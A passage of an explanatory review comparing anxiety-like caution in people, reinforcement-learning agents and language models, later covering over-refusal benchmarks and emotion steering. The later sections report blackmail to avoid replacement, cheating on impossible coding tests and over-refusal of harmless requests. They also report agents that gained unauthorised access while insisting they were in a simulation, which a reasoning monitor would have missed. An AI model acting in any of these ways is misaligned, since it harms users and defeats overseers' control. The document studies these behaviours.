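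They suggest several reasons for the mismatch. Charpentier's anxious participants all met the criteria for a disorder, and everyone in that study had to memorise pictures while deciding. Ferrari's participants saw the result of every gamble and earned a bonus for their total winnings, which may have encouraged them to take risks. The new finding also depended on the model's assumptions. It was significant when the model assumed separate populations of high- and low-anxiety people, but with a single population, which fitted slightly better, the correlation between anxiety and loss aversion was not significant (p = 0.072). *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals* had earlier reported a correlation of only −0.03 between trait anxiety (a person's general tendency to be anxious) and ordinary loss aversion in 28 people.

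The disagreement matters for therapy. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that therapy should make patients less sensitive to risk, while Ferrari and colleagues suggested that therapists should also consider loss aversion.

### Learning when the odds change

A good learner adjusts its learning rate to its surroundings. The rate should be high when the best option keeps changing, because recent outcomes are then the most informative, and low when the odds are fixed but outcomes are noisy, because each outcome then means little. In 2015 Michael Browning and colleagues tested people's learning under the threat of electric shocks, in a stable environment and a changeable one, in either order. They reported that people with high trait anxiety raised their learning rates less in the changeable environment than people with low trait anxiety did. Yamamori and Robinson cite similar findings from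 experiments with rewards and with social decisions.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, proposed that the same pattern could instead arise because anxious people underestimate noise. They would then take ordinary bad luck as a sign that the odds had changed, so their learning rate would be high even in a stable environment and would have little room to rise. A simulation of this idea reproduced an earlier finding, from 122 people, that those with anxiety were more likely to switch options after a loss.

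McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, varied change and noise separately. Participants looked for a coin under one of two cups. The better cup changed either three or seven times in a block of 135 trials, and the outcomes were either more or less noisy. In the first experiment, with 80 people, noise made the more anxious participants more likely to switch after a loss, much as Piray and Daw would predict. In a preregistered replication with 160 people, anxiety instead affected how often people stayed with a cup after a win, and this effect depended on both change and noise.

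Other attempts have produced further variations:

- *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty* reports a preregistered test of whether anxious people learn faster from punishment. They learned faster from reward instead, when the odds changed slowly and outcomes were noisy.
- *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, a study of 427 people, linked the expectation of change to how anxious people felt at the time, but not to trait anxiety.
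- *Associations between aversive learning processes and transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* reports that people with more physical symptoms of anxiety overestimated how safe they were.
- Hopkins (2021), in *The neuro-computational role of uncertainty in anxiety*, gave the same people several tasks and found that none of the measures of uncertainty was related to any type of anxiety symptom.

A 2025 review, *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, divides this literature into studies in which anxious people have unusual learning rates, studies in which they have trouble adjusting them, and studies that found no relationship.

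### Pooling the studies

*Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) combined 27 articles covering 3,085 people, 1,242 of them patients. Only 14 of the articles reported a separate learning rate for punishment. Averaging the results in the usual way gave patients and controls almost the same punishment learning rate, with a difference of −0.04 standard deviations and a margin of error from −0.31 to 0.23. Patients' choices were more random, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

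Pike and Robinson then tried to make the studies comparable. They used each person's published parameters to simulate how that person would have played five new games, and fitted one set of models to all the simulated choices. Patients now learned faster from punishment, by 0.107 standard deviations, and slightly more slowly from reward, while the difference in randomness almost disappeared. The difference in punishment learning is very small, since a randomly chosen patient would have a higher punishment learning rate than a randomly chosen control only about 53% of the time. Its margin of error, from 0.107 to 0.108, is narrow because the simulations produced millions of data points, and it doesn't measure how much the result would vary with a new group of patients.

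*Reward and punishment learning among people with a lifetime history of anxiety*, published in 2025, matches the simulated result, although in the task with the screams, people with more anxiety learned more slowly from punishment. Kerr and colleagues found a difference in safety learning instead. Fast learning from harm and slow learning from safety can raise people's expectation of harm by the same amount. If harm occurs on 20% of trials, a learner with equal rates will expect it about 20% of the time. Doubling the rate for harm or halving the rate for safety raises that to about 33%. Once the danger has gone, the learner with the halved safety rate takes about twice as long to lose its fear, while the one with the doubled harm rate recovers at the normal speed.

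### Why the results disagree

The punishments in these experiments were loud noises, lost points and a few shocks. Such mild threats may not provoke the avoidance that disrupts a patient's life, but ethics committees do not let researchers threaten volunteers with ruin or public humiliation. Yamamori's participants set the volume of the screams themselves. When the researchers accounted for how unpleasant each person found the sound, anxious people still avoided it more, but there was no longer evidence that they did so because they gave punishment more weight.

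The parameters can also change over time. Yamamori and colleagues retested 57 people at least ten days later. Most measures were fairly stable, with reliabilities between 0.4 and 0.77, but the punishment learning rate had a correlation of −0.45 between sessions. People who learned quickly from punishment the first time tended to learn slowly the second time, so this rate is a poor measure of what a person is generally like.

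Unreliable measures make real links look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the parameter × reliability of the questionnaire)

If the true correlation is 0.3 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.18. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 240 people instead of 85. Small studies can also overestimate effects. With 25 patients and 23 controls, as in the first gambling experiment, a difference has to be at least 0.58 standard deviations to reach significance, so if the true difference is smaller, any significant result will exaggerate it.

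Symptoms of anxiety and depression also overlap. In the smartphone study, their scores had a correlation of 0.71. Results can even depend on which anxiety questionnaire is used. In Ferrari's study, scores on two anxiety questionnaires had a correlation of 0.83, but only one of them was linked to loss aversion.

More than one model can fit the same choices. Someone who would accept £5.85 for the £20 gamble may have a ρ of 0.56, or may have a ρ of 1 and use CVaR with ζ at 0.71. Similarly, patients in *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* appeared to learn more slowly, but the researchers attributed this to the strategies the patients preferred and warned that earlier studies may have mistaken such preferences for differences in learning rate.

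### Two reasons to stay out of a room

Pessimism about one's own later choices and aversion to the worst outcomes can each lead someone to refuse the same option. Suppose a volunteer can earn 2 by entering a room with two exits. The better exit has a 5% chance of a shock worth −10, and the worse exit always gives that shock. Someone who judges by the average outcome and trusts themselves to pick the better exit values the room at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so they go in.

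A pessimist with β at 0.5 gives equal weight to picking the better exit and the worse one, so they value the room at 2 − 0.25 − 5 = −3.25 and stay out. Someone who uses CVaR with ζ at 0.1 is sure of picking the better exit, but counts only the worst tenth of the outcomes there. Half of that tenth are shocks, so they value the room at 2 − 5 = −3 and also stay out, and a researcher who offered only this room could not tell the two people apart.

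Two small changes would distinguish them. In one version, the volunteer commits to the better exit before going in, and the other door locks. In the other version, the volunteer still has to choose an exit, but the better one is completely safe.

| Version of the room | Plain average | Pessimist (β = 0.5) | CVaR (ζ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of exits, 5% risk at the better one | 1.5 | −3.25 | −3 |
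| Better exit fixed in advance, 5% risk | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Choice of exits, better one safe | 2 | −3 | 2 |

The pessimist goes in once there is no choice left to get wrong, whereas a person who uses CVaR does so once a shock is impossible. The choice would have to be so easy that hardly anyone got it wrong, because under either model people who do make mistakes should take them into account. The researchers should also display the odds, so that a wrong belief about the chance of a shock is not mistaken for risk aversion.

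These versions still could not distinguish CVaR from a strong dislike of shocks. Someone who went by the average but felt each shock ten times as strongly would give the same values as the last column. Raising the risk at the fixed exit to 20% would separate the two. Someone using CVaR would then demand at least 10 to go in, because the worst tenth of outcomes would all be shocks, while someone who felt shocks more strongly would demand 20. Asking how much people demand reveals more than a yes-or-no question, and repeating the task on another day would show whether each person's answers are stable.

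Neither model has had a convincing test in anxious people.

### What engineers can and cannot borrow

Engineers can use any of these mechanisms before psychiatrists agree on which ones anxious people show. Klima's agents stayed further from the puddles because their learning rule accounted for the possibility of bad actions, and this effect doesn't depend on whether anxious people think the same way.

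An engineer can't predict how a machine will fail by calling it anxious. Kerr's anxious participants were slow to learn that a place was safe, but a high β would not make a robot slow to learn this, because β does not affect the learning rate. If someone removed a trap and the robot went to look, it would learn that the trap was gone as quickly as any other robot with the same learning rate. Its fault would be to keep fearing a trap that was still there, even after a thousand safe exits. Testing only how quickly it lost its fear of a harmless place could miss that fault.

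An engineer can set β or ζ directly, whereas a psychologist must infer a person's parameters from a few hundred choices. The engineer can also change one parameter at a time and run the agent through all three rooms thousands of times to see which rewards it gives up.

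## Caution and over-caution in language models

A language model has no setting like the β or ζ that an engineer can adjust in a reinforcement-learning agent. It is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. People or other models then score its answers, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Developers use this second stage to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Neither stage normally includes a separate predictor of catastrophe, so any fear-like caution has to come from the writing or the scores.

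### Anxious prompts

Early experiments tested language models with methods used on human volunteers in psychology. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023), Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a questionnaire with 21 statements about anxiety, which it rated from 1 (almost never) to 4 (almost always). Its average rating was 2.20, compared with 1.98 for 300 people. The researchers then had it write about something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a plain fact, and placed the text before each question. The average was 2.53 after the anxious text, 2.03 after the neutral text and 1.77 after the happy text.

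The text also affected how GPT-3.5 played a simple gambling task, in which it chose ten times between two slot machines. It explored more and earned less after the anxious text than after the happy text. Its earnings after the anxious and neutral texts did not differ significantly, so the happy text may have helped more than the anxious text hurt. The extra exploration also doesn't resemble over-avoidance, since the foxes that stopped digging and the timid mice explored too little. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 gave more biased answers about groups of people after the anxious text.

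Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, tested whether calming text could undo the effect of distressing text. They gave GPT-4 a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, on which a score of 45 or more counts as high anxiety in a person. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with no added text and 67.8 after first-person accounts of traumatic events, such as an ambush or a car accident. The average was 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the account. Neutral text raised the score less than any traumatic account did, and after an account it lowered the score less than any exercise did.

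These scores show that the preceding text reliably changes the model's answers in the expected direction. They aren't evidence of a lasting state, because the researchers presented each of the 20 statements separately, with the whole account before it. A model trained to continue human writing will tend to agree with "I am tense" after reading about an ambush, because that is how such an account would continue. Ben-Zion and colleagues call the model's "state anxiety" a metaphor, and they did not test whether it affected any other task. Psychologists have compared people's scores with their symptoms and behaviour, so a score of 67.8 is informative about a person, but we can't assume that the same score predicts anything about GPT-4.

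*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) includes two useful checks. After giving models the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety questionnaire, the researchers asked the models whether they recognised it, since a model that has read about a questionnaire may reproduce typical answers. They also inserted everyday tasks, such as a request for a recipe, to see whether themes from the earlier answers carried over. Such carry-over would show only that text still in the conversation was affecting the model's responses.

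A better test is whether emotional text changes decisions. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Iowa Gambling Task, where a player draws from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money overall because of penalties, while the other two pay $50 per draw and make a profit overall. Before playing, small open models were prompted to imagine scenes designed to evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety. The models learned to prefer the profitable decks, but on average the emotion had no significant effect on their choices, although emotion does affect people's choices in this task. Anger made one model settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier but made another settle later.

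With 18 games per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Its result is still a reason not to generalise from GPT-3.5 to all language models. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) also found that the effect of emotional wording depends on the input. Choosing an emotion for each input improved performance more reliably than using the same emotion for all of them.

### Finding and changing an emotion inside a model

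Researchers can also look inside the model. As it processes text, each layer of the network represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called activations. If a concept corresponds to a consistent pattern in these numbers, researchers can find the pattern, measure its strength and increase it.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without naming it. They fed the stories back through the model, recorded the activations and calculated

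emotion vector = average activations for that emotion − average activations for all emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. To check that the vectors reflected meaning and not just vocabulary, they used messages that differed only in a number, such as the dose of a painkiller someone had taken. The strength of the emotion vectors changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

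To test whether a vector affects behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model is working, which they call steering:

new activations = old activations + s × L × (emotion vector ÷ its length)

Here L is the typical length of the activations and s is the steering strength. When s is 0.05, the addition is 5% as large as the activations. A negative s reduces the emotion.

One test was a fictional scenario in which an AI system reads company emails showing that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the system used the affair to blackmail the executive. They tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test.

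| Steering (strength 0.05) | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More desperate | 72% |
| Less desperate | 0% |
| More calm | 0% |
| Less calm | 66% |

Another test used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. When the researchers raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same change to the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

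Whether an emotion is pleasant is not a reliable guide to how it affects a model's safety. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Reducing "nervous" increased it, and the model then justified the blackmail confidently and with few moral reservations, so something like nervousness may have been restraining it. Increasing the "afraid" vector made the model harsher towards users, while increasing the "calm" vector made it more likely to agree with users who were wrong, which would be a serious fault in a model that gives medical advice.

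Desperation and nervousness therefore had opposite effects, although both are responses to threat. A strong signal of danger can make behaviour worse when the only apparent escape is harmful, as when the simulated pedestrian walked into the road to stop its penalties.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting mood. The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the AI system. The researchers stress that their results do not show that the model feels anything. But the vectors can affect behaviour without affecting tone. Steering the model towards "desperate" led it to cheat while its language stayed calm and orderly, so a questionnaire or a monitor that checks for emotional wording could miss the cause.

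### A fear direction that lowers the threshold

The closest counterpart to fear comes from *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026), which used a small vision-language model to inspect buildings after earthquakes. The model identified only ten of the 37 unsafe buildings in a test set of 65, and it never called a safer building unsafe. Zhou derived a fear direction from frightening and neutral photographs that showed no structural damage, then added it while the model assessed the buildings.

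| Method | Unsafe buildings identified (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 0 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 |
| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| Lower threshold for the model's own probabilities | 25 | 13 |

Zhou used signal detection theory to work out what had changed. It separates how well an observer distinguishes danger from safety, d′, from how much evidence the observer requires before raising an alarm, c:

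d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the proportion of unsafe buildings that the model identifies, F is the proportion of the other buildings that it wrongly calls unsafe, and z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Adding the fear direction lowered c from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model became more cautious and needed much less evidence to call a building unsafe. It also lowered d′ from 1.52 to 1.03, so the model became slightly worse at telling which buildings were dangerous.

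The change was worthwhile in this test because the model found 18 more unsafe buildings in exchange for ten false alarms. But more than half of the buildings in the test were unsafe. In a town where only 5% of 1,000 buildings were unsafe, the model would find about 24 more of them at the same rates and produce about 340 false alarms. The change would still be sensible if each false alarm meant a short visit from an inspector, but it could be over-avoidance if each one meant evacuating a hospital.

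Adding a random direction of the same size or a direction for happiness had no significant effect, so the result depended on which direction Zhou added. However, the neurons that the model needed for recognising fear in photographs contributed nothing to the effect on building ratings. This makes it less certain that the model itself uses the added direction to represent fear. The test was also small, and the original model gave the correct safety rating, out of three options, to only 40% of buildings.

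### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, is the easiest form of over-avoidance to measure in most language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program but contains words that also appear in violent requests.

Training on scores can produce this error. Suppose developers score a helpful answer to a harmless request as 1, a refusal as 0 and a harmful answer as −9. A model that can't tell whether a request is harmful gets the best average score by refusing whenever the chance of harm is above 10%. If the developers lower the score for a harmful answer to −19, the threshold drops to 5%, and the model refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes this side effect in real models, which refuse more harmless requests that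 resemble harmful ones when developers strengthen their safety training.

A few requests are hard to judge, so some refusals of harmless requests are worth accepting, as false alarms are with a smoke detector. Refusing the question about Python is still unjustified, because anyone who understands the question can see that it is harmless.

Researchers measure over-refusal with benchmarks of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest pairs its safe requests with unsafe ones that have a similar structure. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on these and two other benchmarks, measuring how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful ones. The table shows the OR-Bench results for five of the models.

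| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of giving harmful answers was only −0.03. If the models differed only in their threshold for refusing, those that refused more harmless requests would give fewer harmful answers, so they must also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, while Airavata-7B refused many harmless requests and still gave many harmful answers.

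The models in this audit are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may have quite different rates of refusals and harmful answers. The figures for refusals are more reliable than those for harmful answers, because Al Hasan and Biswas used two other language models to classify the responses, and the two sets of labels matched closely for refusals but often differed for harm.

Over-refusal remains common in newer models that work with sound. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Adding a written description of the background reduced the average refusal rate for every model tested, so at least some of the refusals came from a lack of context.

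A refusal rate also counts all refusals equally. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from a direct answer, through a partial answer or a plain refusal, to a response that also rejects safe related requests, lectures the user or ends the conversation. A graded scale is closer to how one would measure avoidance in an animal, since an animal that takes a short detour gives up much less than one that never leaves its burrow.

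### Fear of similar words

Many of these refusals look like fear generalisation. Llama-3-8B refused to answer a message from someone who was proud of being Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that merely mentioning a group can trigger a refusal, even when the message is not hostile. Howard's robot made the same kind of mistake when it treated a red car as a threat.

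Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests let developers check whether they have corrected over-refusal. If a change in training makes a model refuse fewer requests of both kinds, the change has mainly moved the model's threshold for refusing. If the model refuses fewer harmless requests but just as many harmful ones, it has become better at telling them apart. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far the training updates from harmful requests share directions with the updates that produce refusals.

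Developers can also read the requests a model refused, see which were harmless, and use those to correct the model. This gives them an advantage over the foxes, which could not find out what was in a burrow without digging.

### Discounting signs of danger

Language models can also be far too bold. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

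One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of this evidence to separate copies of the model, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Stronger hints made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

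An agent that is unsure whether its actions have real consequences should give weight to the possibility that they do. Suppose finishing an exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real company does 1,000 units of harm on the same scale. If a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, the expected harm of going ahead is still 10, which outweighs the benefit of finishing, so the model should stop and check, or ask someone.

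This calculation depends on the 99% estimate being accurate. If the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, a fear penalty based on its own estimate will be too small to stop it. A separate judge might do better, but it would have to examine the evidence independently. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

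### Mechanism and resemblance

A comparison with fear is mechanistic if the same kind of quantity plays the same role in both cases, so that changing it has similar effects. Zhou's experiment comes closest to this standard. Adding the fear direction made the model raise the alarm on weaker evidence, and subtracting it made the model require stronger evidence, much as a frightened animal flees at fainter signs of danger. The shared mechanism is a movable threshold for responding to danger. However, the fear direction came from photographs rather than from any harm to the model.

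Training on scores is mathematically related to the earlier models, because a larger penalty for harm lowers the threshold for refusing just as it lowers the threshold for running away. But this is true of any learner that weighs two kinds of mistake, with or without fear. An ordinary conversation also does not change the language model's stored weights, so nothing in it corresponds to an animal updating its prediction after each shock or gradually losing its fear.

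The emotion vectors affect the model's behaviour, but Sofroniew and colleagues trace them to what the model learned about characters in human writing. Strengthening the "desperate" vector makes the model act more like a desperate person in a story. Nobody has shown that the vector alters how the model values future outcomes, so it would be wrong to treat this as a change in β or ζ.

Over-refusal resembles fear generalisation more closely than questionnaire scores resemble anxiety, but the benchmarks mainly test whether a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. Psychologists measure how an animal's response weakens as a tone becomes less like the one that came before a shock. Researchers could do the same with requests, changing them in small steps from plainly harmful to plainly harmless while keeping the alarming words, then repeating the series without those words. If refusals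 depended more on the words than on the harm, the model would be generalising from the wrong feature.
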